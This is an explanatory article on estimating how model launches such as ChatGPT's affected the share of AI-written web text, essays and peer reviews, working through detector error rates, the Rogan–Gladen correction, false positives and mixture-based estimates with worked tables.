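# Inferring the causal effect of AI model releases from detector-based trends in AI content

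## What is claimed when a model launch is said to have raised the amount of AI content?

Large language models are computer programs that write text by repeatedly predicting the next word fragment, or token. Since OpenAI released its chatbot ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, companies, journalists and academics have tried to estimate how much published text comes from such models. Writers seldom have to disclose AI use, so most estimates rely on detectors, programs that classify a text as human or AI from its wording alone. An analyst usually runs a detector over documents with known dates, plots the flagged share against time and looks at how it changes after a model launch.

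In a much-repeated example, the marketing agency Graphite's *AI Now Writes as Many Online Articles as Humans* puts the share of new English-language web articles that are primarily AI-generated at 35.9% twelve months after ChatGPT's launch, and describes the growth as "coinciding with" that launch. Axios' *AI hasn't overtaken human writers online* (2026) repeated the figure as the level reached within a year of ChatGPT's release. Many readers will infer that the launch caused the growth, though neither article states this. Judging the implied claim requires finding out what the 35.9% measures and then asking what the share would have been without the launch.

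### What a detector does

Most detectors belong to one of two families. The first is trained classifiers, which learn from examples. Emi and Spero (2024), in *Technical Report on the Pangram AI-Generated Text Classifier*, describe how their company built Pangram, a commercial detector that many studies in this field use. They started with a pool of about 28 million human documents dated 2021 or earlier, had language models write counterparts that closely matched the content of some of them, and trained a neural network to tell the two apart. They then ran the network on the rest of the pool, generated AI counterparts for the human texts it wrongly flagged, and trained it again.

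The other family needs little or no training data and works from predictability. A language model gives every token a probability in the light of the tokens before it. The log-perplexity of a text is the average of the negative logarithms of those probabilities:

log-perplexity = −(1/L) · Σ log P(token i | earlier tokens), for a text of L tokens.

Machine text tends to have low perplexity, because a model's own choices look probable to a similar model. But perplexity alone is misleading when the subject is odd. *Spotting LLMs With Binoculars* (Hans, Schwarzschild and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a GPT-4 paragraph about a capybara who is an astrophysicist, which has a higher perplexity than the average human text. The paper's detector, Binoculars, therefore divides the log-perplexity by a baseline, which measures how improbable one model's predictions are under a closely related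 model. The capybara paragraph scores 0.73, below the cut-off of 0.901, so Binoculars correctly flags it as machine text.

General-purpose chatbots have recently become a third option. In *Frontier models need only one text*, Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues (2026) asked such models who wrote a given text. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon identified 97% of fully AI-written texts, the same share as Pangram 4.1, and wrongly flagged one of 9,687 human-written texts.

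Detectors usually return a score or one of several labels, and the analyst has to decide which results count as AI. Pangram gives the proportions of a text that it classes as human, AI-assisted and AI. GPTZero, another commercial detector, gives a label (human, mixed or AI) with a confidence score. Schnell (2026) points out in *Who Wrote This?* that a figure such as "98% AI" may be a share of sentences, or a model score rescaled to look like a probability, rather than the probability that a machine wrote the text. Analysts also treat labels differently. Graphite counts GPTZero's "mixed" as AI, while the research group Epoch AI, which tested three detectors on passages of known origin, counted "mixed" as a miss when a model had written the whole passage. This choice affects error rates. In *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized* (2026), Pangram's false alarms on essays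 from before ChatGPT were very rare when only its "AI" label counted and much more common when "mixed" counted as well.

The measured amount of AI content depends on how AI content is defined. Here, AI-generated text is text that a model wrote entirely, and AI-assisted text is text that a person wrote and a model substantially edited or extended. Where to draw the line between these categories and ordinary human writing is a matter of convention. Desai and colleagues used some benchmarks that count a human text as AI prose after any pass through a model, even if the edit changed only about 2% of the words, whereas Pangram applies its AI-assisted label only above a threshold of editing. Two studies can therefore report different amounts of AI content in the same documents without either having made an error.

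Measures of the amount of AI content can also differ in which documents they count. Pew Research Center's *How Much of the Internet Is Written With AI?* (2026) found signs of AI authorship on 10% of English-language pages in a July 2026 snapshot of the web, but on more than a third of the subset published after ChatGPT's release. The 10% is a share of the stock, meaning all the documents that exist at a date, while Graphite's 35.9% is a share of the flow, meaning the documents newly published around a date. A model launch affects the flow, and the stock changes slowly as new pages are added.

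### From flag rate to prevalence

Four quantities are enough to state what a detector study measures.

- The flag rate, q, is the share of documents in a sample that the detector labels as AI text, before any correction.
- The prevalence, p, is the true share of documents that are AI text under a stated definition.
- The sensitivity, Se, is the share of AI texts that the detector flags.
- The false-positive rate, F, is the share of human-written texts that it flags by mistake.

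Flags come from two sources, AI texts that the detector catches and human texts that it gets wrong, so

q = p·Se + (1 − p)·F.

The difference J = Se − F, which statisticians call Youden's index, is how much the flag rate q changes per unit change in prevalence p when the error rates are fixed. A ten-point rise in p then raises q by 10J points. A perfect detector has J = 1, and at J = 0 the flag rate carries no information about prevalence.

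A detector's J depends on the kind of text it is applied to. Visokay, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content*, applied a version of this equation to 5.1 million web pages from 2019 to 2026. For Open Pangram, a freely available relative of the commercial product, they estimated J at 0.58 to 0.97 on different sorts of English and bilingual pages and at 0.37 on pages in other languages. A ten-point rise in the share of AI text would therefore raise the share flagged by about four to nearly ten points, depending on the pages. For Binoculars, they estimated J at between −0.06 and 0.04, although Hans and colleagues had found that it detected over 90% of ChatGPT's output at a false-positive rate of 0.01% on news stories, student essays and creative writing. A study that takes sensitivity and false-positive rate from a benchmark is therefore assuming that they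 also hold for the texts it examines.

Now take two dates, one before a launch and one after. Writing Δ for the change between them, and using the average over the two dates for J and p wherever they appear without a Δ, the change in the flag rate splits exactly into three parts:

Δq = J·Δp + p·ΔSe + (1 − p)·ΔF.

Using the averages leaves no remainder, whereas using the starting values would leave an extra term for the interaction of the changes. Visokay and colleagues use the same method, which they credit to Kitagawa (1955), to separate growth in AI text within groups of websites from changes in the groups' sizes.

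Only J·Δp reflects a change in the amount of AI content. The other two terms come from changes in the detector's error rates, called detector drift. An invented example shows how the three terms combine.

| | Before launch | After launch | Change (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prevalence p | 10% | 20% | +10 |
| Sensitivity Se | 80% | 90% | +10 |
| False-positive rate F | 2% | 3% | +1 |
| Flag rate q | 9.8% | 20.4% | +10.6 |

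The average J is 0.825 and the average p is 0.15. The extra AI text contributes 8.25 points to the rise in flags, the higher sensitivity 1.5 points, and the extra false alarms 0.85 points. The imperfect detector understates the growth in prevalence, but the drift in its error rates coincidentally offsets this, so the flag rate rises by about as much as prevalence does. Had prevalence stayed at 10% while the error rates changed as in the table, the flag rate would still have risen from 9.8% to 11.7%.

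A detector's sensitivity can drift even when the detector stays the same. Graphite ran all its articles through its detectors in April and May 2026, so a software update between 2022 and 2026 cannot explain its curve, but changes in the text still could. *Large Language Model Turnover Undermines Screening for Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Scientific Writing* (2026) reports that the share of AI-rewritten abstracts that Pangram misses depends strongly on which version of the model rewrote them. Epoch AI found that three detectors missed at most 1% of passages written from a plain prompt, but 10% to 18% of those in which the model imitated a particular author's style. If people learn to prompt more carefully, Se falls and the flag rate falls with it, even if the share of AI text stays the same.

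The flag rate is one number, but the equation has three unknowns. F can be estimated from documents written before usable chatbots existed. Se on later documents can't be estimated in a similar way, because nobody knows which of them are AI text. Visokay and colleagues concede that, after the early years, they can separate a shift in sensitivity from a change in prevalence only by assuming how far sensitivity is likely to have moved.

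### The effect of a launch

Suppose all this has gone well and an analyst knows the prevalence p at each date. The causal question is still open. The effect of a release on the amount of AI content at time t is

effect(t) = p(t) with the release − p(t) without it.

The claim compares the prevalence of AI content at some date after the release, which a detector study estimates, with the prevalence at the same date in a world that differs only in that the release did not happen. The second quantity can't be observed. A before-and-after comparison uses the prevalence before the release in its place, which is correct only if prevalence would not have changed without the release. Other designs use a comparison group. For example, *Informational Help-Seeking on Reddit Did Not Decline After ChatGPT* (2026) subtracts the change in detector scores in control communities from the change in the communities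 of interest.

The prevalence of AI content can change for many reasons besides the release in question, including other releases and price cuts. *The Role of AI in Online Reviews* (Lerman, Rigbi and Dover, 2026) lists ten dates in 2023 and 2024 on which OpenAI alone lowered a price or released a model. The input price of the standard version of GPT-3.5 Turbo fell from $0.002 per thousand tokens in March 2023 to $0.0005 in January 2024. GPT-4o, the cheaper GPT-4o mini and a halving of GPT-4o's input price all arrived between mid-May and early August 2024, so a quarterly series can hardly separate their effects.

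People who never open a chatbot may still produce AI-assisted text once their word processor or search engine has a feature that drafts it. These features come out on their own schedule, often months after the model they run on.

Slow adoption makes the timing even less clear. Pew reports that around half of US adults now use chatbots, and 24% of all US adults use them daily, so about half do not use them yet. Visokay and colleagues estimate that the share of web pages with AI-generated or AI-edited text grew by 4.6 percentage points a year between early 2023 and early 2025, and by 8.1 percentage points a year after that. The faster growth could be a late effect of the 2022 launch, an effect of better and cheaper models, or both, and the trend alone does not show how much each contributed.

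Finally, the mix of documents changes. A web archive that picks up more commercial sites will contain more AI text even if the share of AI text on each site stays the same. The mix also affects error rates. Open Pangram's false-positive rate on pages from before 2022 was 4.5% for pages in English only and 28.5% for pages that combined English with another language, so a sample with a growing share of bilingual pages will produce more false positives. In the same archive, pages of 300 words or more grew from 49% to 54% of the total, and detectors work better on longer texts.

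### Three claims under one sentence

"AI content rose with the launch of ChatGPT" can carry any of three claims, and each needs different evidence.

The weakest claim describes a trend: there was more AI text after the launch than before. Graphite's data support it well. Its detectors flagged between 1.4% and 1.8% of articles from before ChatGPT. If false alarms alone explained the 35.9% flagged a year later, the detectors would have had to misflag human writing about twenty times as often. The exact level is less certain, because Graphite measured the detectors' sensitivity on articles by GPT-5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6, none of which existed in 2023. When the rise is small, even its direction is harder to establish. *Echoes of Automation* (2025) places the first noticeable increase in AI-written opinion articles in the last quarter of 2022, "coinciding with" ChatGPT's release,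 but ChatGPT was available for only one month of that quarter. Some of the flagged items in the study's broadcast and radio material also look like weather forecasts and subscription notices made from templates.

A stronger claim is that the arrival of usable chatbots caused the rise. The before-and-after comparison works best for this claim, because the starting level was flat and close to zero. In Pew's samples, Open Pangram flagged between 1.04% and 1.09% of .com pages at four half-yearly readings from January 2021 to July 2022, then 1.63% in January 2023 and 9.35% in January 2026. It is hard to think of another cause for so much machine-like prose on the web. Older tools may explain a little of the flagged text. *Rising Prevalence of Detected AI-Generated Text in Medical Literature* (2026) found that up to 2.2% of articles in a month were flagged before generative AI became popular. It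 suggests that these were mostly false positives, though article spinners, grammar correctors and translation software may have contributed. The effect of one company's launch is a separate question. If OpenAI had held ChatGPT back, a competitor might have released something similar some months later. The effect of the launch would then be only the AI text that appeared because chatbots came sooner, which is much less than all the AI text published since.

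The most demanding claim is that one particular later model raised the amount of AI content by a given number of percentage points. Shen and Wang (2026) come close to this claim in *Detecting AI-Generated Content in Academic Peer Reviews*. Their detector flagged 1.7% of peer reviews at the journal *Nature Communications* in 2024 and 12.3% in 2025, a rise they describe as gradual, with the steepest growth between the third and fourth quarters of 2024. They suggest that GPT-4o, which OpenAI made available to free users in May 2024, may partly explain the trend. The counterfactual is a world in which reviewers still have the earlier ChatGPT and its rivals, and in which use was probably growing anyway. A reviewer who switches from an older model to GPT-4o does not increase the prevalence of AI content, but may raise the flag rate if the detector flags GPT-4o's prose more readily. Shen and Wang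 trained their detector on synthetic reviews from a single model, DeepSeek Reasoner, and say that they do not know how well it works on reviews generated by ChatGPT.

Some study designs isolate single releases. Lerman and colleagues compared unverified with verified reviews on the consumer site Trustpilot in the days around OpenAI's announcements, and found that the unverified ones turned more negative after new models came out. This is evidence that particular releases change what people post, but Lerman and colleagues state that they cannot estimate how much of the posted text is AI-written.

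## How do false positives distort the estimated share of AI text, and can they be subtracted?

A detector that seldom misjudges human writing can still be wrong about most of the texts it flags if few of the texts are AI-generated. Statisticians call this the base-rate problem. Schnell illustrates it with 10,000 essays and a detector that has 95% sensitivity and a 5% false-positive rate. If 1% of the essays are AI-generated, the detector catches 95 of those 100 but also flags 495 of the 9,900 human ones, so only 95 of its 590 flags (about 16%) are correct. If half of the essays are AI-generated, the same detector flags 4,750 of them and 250 human essays, so 95% of its flags are correct.

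The flag rate has a similar problem. The table shows the flag rate, q = p·Se + (1 − p)·F, for Schnell's detector at five levels of prevalence.

| Prevalence p | Flag rate q | Share of flags that are right |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 5.0% | 0% |
| 1% | 5.9% | 16% |
| 5% | 9.5% | 50% |
| 20% | 23.0% | 83% |
| 50% | 50.0% | 95% |

False positives add (1 − p)·F to the flag rate and missed AI texts subtract p·(1 − Se), where p is the true share of AI text, F is the false positive rate and Se is the detector's sensitivity. When p is zero, the flag rate exceeds the true share by F. The excess shrinks as AI text spreads and disappears at p = F/(F + 1 − Se). With these error rates, that happens at 50%, where 250 false positives cancel 250 misses. Above that point, the flag rate is lower than the true share.

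False positives therefore distort the estimate most just after a launch, when prevalence is still low, as in the first rows of the table. An analyst who reads the 5.9% in the second row as the share of AI text gets a figure about six times the true share. False positives also make relative growth look smaller. If prevalence triples from 1% to 3%, the flag rate rises only from 5.9% to 7.7%. The difference in percentage points between two dates is more accurate, as long as F stays the same. Here the flag rate rises by 1.8 points, which is close to the true rise of 2.

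### The Rogan–Gladen correction

If the error rates are known, prevalence follows from the flag rate by simple algebra. Collecting the terms in p gives

q = F + p·(Se − F),

and solving for p gives

p = (q − F)/(Se − F).

The numerator subtracts the flags that a sample with no AI text would still produce. Dividing by J, the denominator, scales the remainder up to allow for AI texts that the detector misses. Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published this correction in 1978 for screening tests in epidemiology, which also produce false positives and false negatives.

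Suppose that a detector with a sensitivity of 98% flags 5% of a month's articles. If its false-positive rate is 1.8%, the corrected estimate is (0.05 − 0.018)/(0.98 − 0.018), or 3.3%. If its false-positive rate is 4.5%, the estimate is 0.005/0.935, or 0.5%. Both rates would look respectable in a product description, yet one implies six times as much AI text as the other. At higher flag rates the choice of F matters far less and sensitivity takes over as the main worry:

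| Flag rate q | F = 1.8%, Se = 98% | F = 4.5%, Se = 98% | F = 1.8%, Se = 80% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 3.3% | 0.5% | 4.1% |
| 20% | 18.9% | 16.6% | 23.3% |
| 50% | 50.1% | 48.7% | 61.6% |

Setting the false positive rate F one point too low makes the estimated AI share too high by about (1 − p)/J points, where p is the true share and J = Se − F. Setting the sensitivity Se one point too high makes the estimate too low by about p/J points. In the first months after a launch, when p is small, an error in F carries over almost fully into the estimate, while an error in Se has little effect.

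Analysts have to estimate both error rates from samples, so the corrected figure is less certain than the flag rate. If q, F and Se come from separate samples, the variance of the estimate (the square of its standard error) is approximately

Var(p) ≈ [Var(q) + (1 − p)²·Var(F) + p²·Var(Se)] / J².

Suppose the 3.3% estimate above comes from 2,000 articles, with F measured on 1,000 human texts and Se on 500 AI texts. Treating the error rates as exact gives a 95% interval of about 2.3% to 4.3%. Including their uncertainty widens it to about 2.0% to 4.6%, and nearly all of the widening comes from F. Even if the detector flagged none of the 1,000 human texts, that result would still be compatible with a true false positive rate of up to about 0.3%.

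With F at 4.5%, the same sample sizes give an interval from −1.2% to 2.2%. The formula returns a negative number whenever the flag rate falls below the assumed F. Since a share of AI text can't be negative, analysts commonly report zero instead. This is reasonable for a single published figure, but it distorts a time series. Suppose a control period contains no AI text, and monthly estimates scatter around zero with a standard error of 0.9 points. About half of them will be negative, and replacing those with zero raises the average monthly estimate to nearly 0.4%. Clipping the estimates this way also makes the baseline look less variable than it was, which can make a later rise seem sharper. Tests for a jump at a launch date should use the unclipped values.

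### Measuring false positives on older text

The usual way to find F is to run the detector on documents from a control period and count every flag as an error. Graphite did this with 15,700 web articles dated from January 2020 to November 2022 and got rates of 1.4% to 1.8% for its three commercial detectors. It averages the three detectors' flagged shares for each quarter and does not describe subtracting false positives. Correcting for the three detectors' average error rates would have lowered its best-known figure, 35.9% a year after ChatGPT's launch, only to about 35.2%. But in a month with a true AI share of 1%, false positives would outnumber the real AI articles.

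The method depends on the text being as old as its date. Graphite says its articles come from the March 2026 edition of Common Crawl, a public archive made by regular scans of the web. If it used the text from that scan, an article dated 2021 may have been rewritten with a chatbot since, so some of the flags may be correct. Visokay and colleagues avoid this by taking their control pages from 30 Common Crawl scans made before January 2022, so the text cannot include later rewrites.

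They also tested whether the flags in those old scans were really errors. Open Pangram, their main detector, flagged 1,593 pages in a random subsample of 20,100. The commercial Pangram 4 flagged only two pages in the same subsample, neither of them among the 1,593. Agreement would have been weak evidence because both detectors come from the same developer, but they disagreed on every flagged page. On a benchmark of known AI texts, Pangram 4 missed only 4% of those that Open Pangram caught, so it should have flagged most of the 1,593 pages if they were early machine text.

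A little of the text from before 2022 was written by models such as GPT-2 and GPT-3. Counting it as human makes the false positive rate F too high and the corrected prevalence too low, which is a conservative error. The error grows as the end of the control period moves closer to ChatGPT's launch.

### A correction that changes the answer: review papers on arXiv

In October 2025, arXiv, where researchers post papers, stopped accepting unpublished review and position papers in computer science, citing a rise in AI-generated submissions. *LLM-Generated or Human-Written?* (Elazar and Antoniak, 2026) tested whether reviews contain more AI text than other papers. The study used a language model to classify papers from their titles and abstracts, then applied two methods to the abstracts: Pangram and a mixture estimate called Alpha, which uses the adjectives in a group of papers to estimate the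 group's AI share without labelling individual papers.

Pangram produced no false positives on computer science papers from 2020 to 2022, while Alpha estimated an AI share of 13.1% for reviews and 1.9% for other papers. Grammar checkers may explain a little of this, but Elazar and Antoniak treat it as error in the method and remove it with the Rogan–Gladen formula, using a separate false positive rate F for each group. They assume that Alpha misses no AI text, so sensitivity (Se) is 1 and the formula becomes p = (q − F)/(1 − F).

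After the correction, Alpha gives 12.9% for reviews and 6.2% for other papers in 2023. The formula implies raw figures of about 24% and 8%, so the correction shrinks the gap from about 16 points to about 7. Using a single F for all papers would have left much of the false gap in place, because before ChatGPT existed, reviews already resembled AI text more than other papers did.

Even after correction for false positives, reviews seem to have a higher share of AI text than other papers. In 2025, Pangram, which needed no correction, flagged 43.3% of reviews and 23.3% of other papers, and the corrected Alpha figures are 28.2% and 18.9%. Because there are so many more ordinary papers, Elazar and Antoniak estimate almost six AI-written ones for each AI-written review, and they doubt that the ban will save arXiv's moderators much work. The two methods' estimates differ widely, but false positives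 can't explain the gap, since even the raw Alpha figure for reviews in 2025, about 38%, is below Pangram's.

Setting Se to 1 makes the corrected figures too low if Alpha misses AI text. Elazar and Antoniak also acknowledge that their correction assumes the false-positive pattern stays the same over time and does not interact with actual AI use. A flagged abstract is limited evidence about the rest of the paper. When they ran Pangram on the full text of 430 papers with flagged abstracts, it flagged 58%. Many authors seem to use a model for the abstract and write much of the paper themselves.

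### How the choice of label multiplies false alarms

In *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized*, Isley, Gaebler and Goel examined 7,462 applications to a US public policy master's program from 2020 to 2025. Each applicant submitted at least five essays. The 2022 deadline was 1 December, one day after ChatGPT's release, so the 2020 to 2022 rounds can serve as the control period. The table gives the range over those three years for four ways of counting a flag, and the share of applicants with at least one flagged essay in 2025.

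| What counts as AI | Essays flagged, 2020–2022 | Applicants flagged, 2020–2022 | Applicants flagged, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPTZero: "AI", high confidence | 0.1–0.3% | 0.5–1.4% | 56.1% |
| GPTZero: "AI" or "mixed", any confidence | 1.0–1.6% | 4.7–6.8% | 75.6% |
| Pangram: "AI" | 0.0–0.1% | 0.2–0.5% | 45.9% |
| Pangram: "AI" or "mixed" | 1.4–2.8% | 6.3–11.9% | 63.0% |

Counting "mixed" labels as positives raises the false positive rate per essay from at most a few in a thousand to between 1% and 3%. The rate per applicant is higher still, because an applicant with five essays gives the detector five chances to be wrong. If errors on different essays were independent, a 1.4% rate per essay would give 1 − 0.986⁵, or 6.8%, per applicant. Pangram's actual rate per applicant in 2020 was 6.3%. A false positive rate F measured on essays therefore can't be used to correct a share of applicants.

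Subtracting false positives does not bring the four rules into agreement. With the average F of about 8.5% and perfect sensitivity, the 63.0% in the last row falls to about 60%, still well above the 45.9% for Pangram's "AI" label alone. Most of that gap presumably comes from applicants who had AI help but did not have it write the whole essay, so it reflects a difference in definition rather than an error. Isley, Gaebler and Goel used the strict GPTZero rule for their main results, partly because they also wanted to compare AI users with other applicants, and misflagged human writers would blur that comparison. They estimate that each flagged essay lowered an applicant's chance of admission by about 1.5 percentage points.

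Within the control period, the share of essays that Pangram labeled "AI" or "mixed" also rose from 1.4% in 2020 to 2.8% in 2022. The difference is more than three times its standard error, so it is unlikely to be chance. A few applicants may have used earlier AI writing tools, or the essays may have changed in some other way. Either way, a researcher who calibrates on 2022 subtracts twice as much as one who calibrates on 2020.

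### False positives by language, length and site

Developers often set a detector's cut-off so that it flags a chosen share of human texts in a test collection. Visokay and colleagues set Open Pangram's cut-off to flag 1%, but then measured false positive rates of 4.5% on English-only web pages and 28.5% on bilingual ones. Common Crawl's language tags also cover menus and footers, so a "bilingual" page may be an English article on a foreign-language website.

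The rate varied among English-only pages as well:

| English-only pages from before 2022 | Open Pangram | Binoculars |
|---|---|---|
| All | 4.5% | 3.0% |
| .com sites | 5.2% | 3.0% |
| .gov sites | 3.4% | 4.7% |
| .edu sites | 2.2% | 4.9% |
| 500 to 900 characters | 3.7% | 6.9% |
| 1,800 characters or more | 5.9% | 1.3% |
| Most central sites | 7.9% | 3.8% |

The two detectors make mistakes on different kinds of pages. Binoculars makes most of its mistakes on short pages, as expected of a method that averages over words, while Open Pangram makes more on long ones. Binoculars flagged only 2.8% of the bilingual pages. A researcher therefore can't apply one detector's false-positive rate to another, or assume that longer texts are always less likely to be falsely flagged.

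False positives also cluster within sites, which Visokay and colleagues take as a sign that page templates, rather than the writing, trigger the detector. If one site's template triggers it, ten pages from that site are closer to one observation than to ten. An interval computed as if all pages were independent will be too narrow, and one large site joining or leaving the sample can move the flag rate by itself. Visokay and colleagues' model has no separate term for each site because it would need one for each of 505,974 domains, and they list this omission as a limitation.

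Because F differs between groups, the overall F depends on the mix of documents. Suppose that 20% of the pages in a sample are bilingual, the rest are English-only, and nobody uses AI. The flag rate is 0.20 × 28.5% + 0.80 × 4.5% = 9.3%. If the bilingual share then grows to 25%, the flag rate rises by 1.2 points to 10.5%. If this happens around a launch date, the rise will look like an effect of the launch. The Rogan–Gladen correction does not fix this if it uses the old overall rate. With a sensitivity of 90%, subtracting 9.3% from 10.5% and dividing by J gives an estimated AI share of 1.5% instead of 0%.

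The shift in the archive was milder. Bilingual pages rose from 23.9% of the total in 2019 to 25.0% in 2026, which would add about a quarter of a point if they replaced English-only pages. Smaller samples can change much faster, for instance when a news database adds a publisher.

The remedy is to correct within each group and then average the results, weighting each group by its share of the documents at that date. Elazar and Antoniak do this with two groups. Visokay and colleagues group pages by combinations of language, length, type of site and centrality. Some combinations have very few control pages, so they fit all the combinations in one statistical model, which uses data from groups with shared features to help estimate the sparse ones. The model estimates the error rates and the prevalence together, so the published interval includes uncertainty about F. They also allow for the chance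 that F changed after the control period. For a group with F at 4.5%, a change of one standard deviation in either direction would put F at about 2.8% or 7.2%.

The sensitivity figures are much less detailed, with one value for pages that contain English and one for all others. Correcting by group therefore accounts for differences in false positive rates much better than differences in miss rates.

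### Non-native writers

*GPT detectors are biased against non-native English writers* (Liang, Yuksekgonul and colleagues, early 2023) is the best-known evidence that F depends on the writer. The researchers ran seven detectors on 91 human-written essays for the TOEFL, an English test for non-native speakers, and on 88 essays by American eighth-graders. The detectors were almost perfect on the American essays but flagged 61% of the TOEFL essays on average. All seven flagged the same 18 TOEFL essays, which had lower perplexity (more predictable wording) than the rest. People with a limited vocabulary tend to choose predictable words, and several early detectors relied on predictability. When the researchers asked ChatGPT to enrich the vocabulary of the TOEFL essays, the average share flagged fell to about 12%, as Schnell recounts, so using AI made the essays look more human to the detectors.

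These were small samples and first-generation detectors, and the two groups of writers differed in age, topic and type of essay as well as native language. Park, Jeong and Kim (2026), in *Style as a Confound*, remove most of those differences by comparing each text with a version corrected by human editors. They use 135,389 documents by non-native speakers, mostly academic manuscripts and application essays, from an editing company that employs one of the three researchers. On the documents from 2018 to 2022, the false-positive rates of 13 freely available detectors ranged from 0.0% for Binoculars to 100% for a method based on word ranks.

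The extreme values are partly due to the set-up. Park and colleagues converted every detector's score to a scale from 0 to 1 and used a cut-off of 0.5 throughout, without tuning it for any detector. They tested no commercial products. The effect of editing is more informative because the author and content stay the same. Editing raised the false-positive rate of one detector, Fast-DetectGPT, from 25.2% to 31.6% and lowered that of another, MAGE, from 16.7% to 7.6%. If more authors in a journal pay for language editing, the journal's flag rate can rise or fall by several points, depending on the detector, without any use of AI.

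Later work on better-calibrated detectors is more reassuring. Schnell describes a study of essays for the Graduate Record Examination, an admissions test, in which detectors built for that type of essay showed no disadvantage for non-native writers. Isley, Gaebler and Goel found no higher false-positive rate among international applicants or among those who had taken an English test. This matters because GPTZero flagged 69.3% of their international applicants in 2025 and 38.6% of domestic ones. Under the strict rule, it flagged at most 1.4% of all applicants in any control year. Even if all those false positives had been international applicants, they would account for only two or three points of the 31-point gap.

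## How much AI text do population-level estimates find in peer reviews and papers?

Elazar and Antoniak's Alpha figures for arXiv papers came from a mixture method, which estimates the blend of human and AI writing that best accounts for the words in a corpus. Liang, Izzo and colleagues developed the method in *Monitoring AI-Modified Content at Scale* (2024) to measure AI use in peer reviews, which are experts' assessments of papers submitted to a conference or journal. Several machine-learning conferences publish their reviews, so tens of thousands of dated reviews are available from before and after ChatGPT's launch.

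### How the mixture method works

1. Collect text that is certainly human. Liang and colleagues took 40,132 reviews from the 2018 to 2022 editions of the International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR).
2. Have a model write matching text. They gave OpenAI's GPT-4 papers to review, along with the conference's instructions for reviewers.
3. Count words in both sets. For each adjective t, they calculated h(t), the share of human sentences that contain it, and a(t), the share of AI sentences that contain it. Adjectives gave steadier results than adverbs, verbs or nouns. They dropped technical terms.
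4. Calculate how probable a sentence x would be if a person had written it. This is H(x), the product of h(t) over the adjectives in the sentence and of 1 − h(t) over the adjectives missing from it. A(x) is the same product with a(t), for AI writing.
5. Treat the new corpus as a blend, in which a sentence has the probability (1 − α)·H(x) + α·A(x). Here α is the prevalence of AI text, counted in sentences.
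6. Choose the α that makes the whole corpus most probable, which means maximising L(α) = Σ log[(1 − α)·H(x) + α·A(x)] over all its sentences.

Suppose that "commendable" appears in 1% of human sentences, 11% of AI sentences and 2% of a set of new sentences. If a fraction α of the new sentences is AI-written, the expected rate is (1 − α)·1% + α·11%, which equals 2% when α is 10%. This is the Rogan–Gladen correction with a single word as the detector, where the false-positive rate is 1%, the sensitivity is 11% and J is 0.10.

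Now add "intricate", which appears in 2% of human sentences and 12% of AI sentences, and in 280 of the new ones. On its own, this word would put α at 8%. With both words there are four kinds of sentence, and the method fits all four counts at once:

| Adjectives in the sentence | Per 10,000 human | Per 10,000 AI | Observed | Predicted at α = 9.2% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both | 2 | 132 | 14 | 14 |
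| Only "commendable" | 98 | 968 | 186 | 178 |
| Only "intricate" | 198 | 1,068 | 266 | 278 |
| Neither | 9,702 | 7,832 | 9,534 | 9,530 |

An α of 9.2% makes the observed counts most probable, though no value reproduces them exactly. The real method estimates α the same way, using its whole vocabulary of adjectives. It simplifies by treating the adjectives in a sentence as independent, although a reviewer who writes "insightful" is probably more likely to write "commendable" too.

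### Accurate for a corpus, useless for a sentence

In the one-word case, a sentence containing "commendable" has a 55% chance of being AI text when α is 10%, and 89% of AI sentences do not contain the word. This is too little evidence to accuse a reviewer. But the count of 200 has a standard error of only about 14, so α has a standard error of about 1.4 points. Using more words and more sentences reduces the error further. Liang and colleagues report a 95% interval of ±0.2 points for the 27,992 reviews of ICLR 2024.

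That interval covers only chance variation in which sentences the corpus contains, not errors in h(t) and a(t), which a larger corpus would not reduce. If reviewers used another model or edited its output, so that only 6% of their AI sentences contained "commendable", the observed 2% would imply an α of 20%.

Liang and colleagues therefore tested the method on mixtures with known proportions of AI and human reviews. The human reviews came from ICLR 2023, whose review period ended before ChatGPT's launch, and from two other conferences held in 2022.

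| True AI share | Estimate, ICLR 2023 | Estimate, NeurIPS 2022 | Estimate, CoRL 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1.6% | 1.8% | 2.4% |
| 10% | 10.5% | 11.0% | 10.9% |
| 25% | 23.3% | 24.1% | 23.2% |

The method was not trained on data from NeurIPS, a general machine-learning conference, or CoRL, a robotics conference, but its error on both stayed within 2.4 points. The estimates are slightly too high when there is little AI text and slightly too low when there is a lot. On ICLR reviews, they rise by 21.7 points when the true share rises by 25, so J is about 0.87.

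Two published detectors and a conventional classifier trained on the same data did worse. The best of them was off by up to 6.2 percentage points on ICLR reviews and 11.2 on the other conferences. These were early-2024 detectors, and newer commercial products might do better.

The blends are a favourable test partly because their AI reviews came from a prompt similar to the one used to generate the reference text. When Liang and colleagues changed the prompt, the estimate for a true share of 25% fell to 22.2% on ICLR reviews and 21.1% on CoRL reviews. A reference set from the older GPT-3.5 gave consistent results on GPT-4 text. The models and prompts that reviewers used are unknown, so no blend can test the method on them.

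### The first conferences after ChatGPT

Liang and colleagues then applied the method to real reviews.

| Venue | Before ChatGPT | After ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|
| ICLR | 1.6% (2023) | 10.6% (2024) |
| NeurIPS | 1.4% to 1.9% (2019–2022) | 9.1% (2023) |
| CoRL | 2.4% (2021 and 2022) | 6.5% (2023) |
| EMNLP | no reviews available | 16.9% (2023) |
| 15 Nature-family journals | 0.7% to 1.1% (2019–2022) | 1.6% (2023) |

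The pre-ChatGPT estimates match what the method returns for a mixture with no AI text, so they are best read as zero. Estimates for the four conferences held after ChatGPT's release range from 6.5% to 16.9%. The highest is for EMNLP, a language-processing conference whose reviewers may have been the most familiar with the new tools. The 1.6% estimate for the Nature-family journals is within the method's error of the estimates for earlier years.

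Liang and colleagues describe these as shares of text that a model "substantially modified", and two experiments show roughly what that covers. When they had ChatGPT correct only typos and grammar in old human reviews, α rose slightly, but the rise was not statistically significant. When they condensed old reviews into bullet points and had a model expand these into full reviews, the method counted the result as AI text and estimated its share accurately. So α measures machine wording beyond proofreading, even where a person supplied every judgement, though there is no sharp line between the two cases. An α of 10.6% could mean that about one reviewer in ten had a model do all the writing, or that every reviewer had it do about a tenth. Liang and colleagues doubt that many reviewers had ChatGPT write whole reviews.

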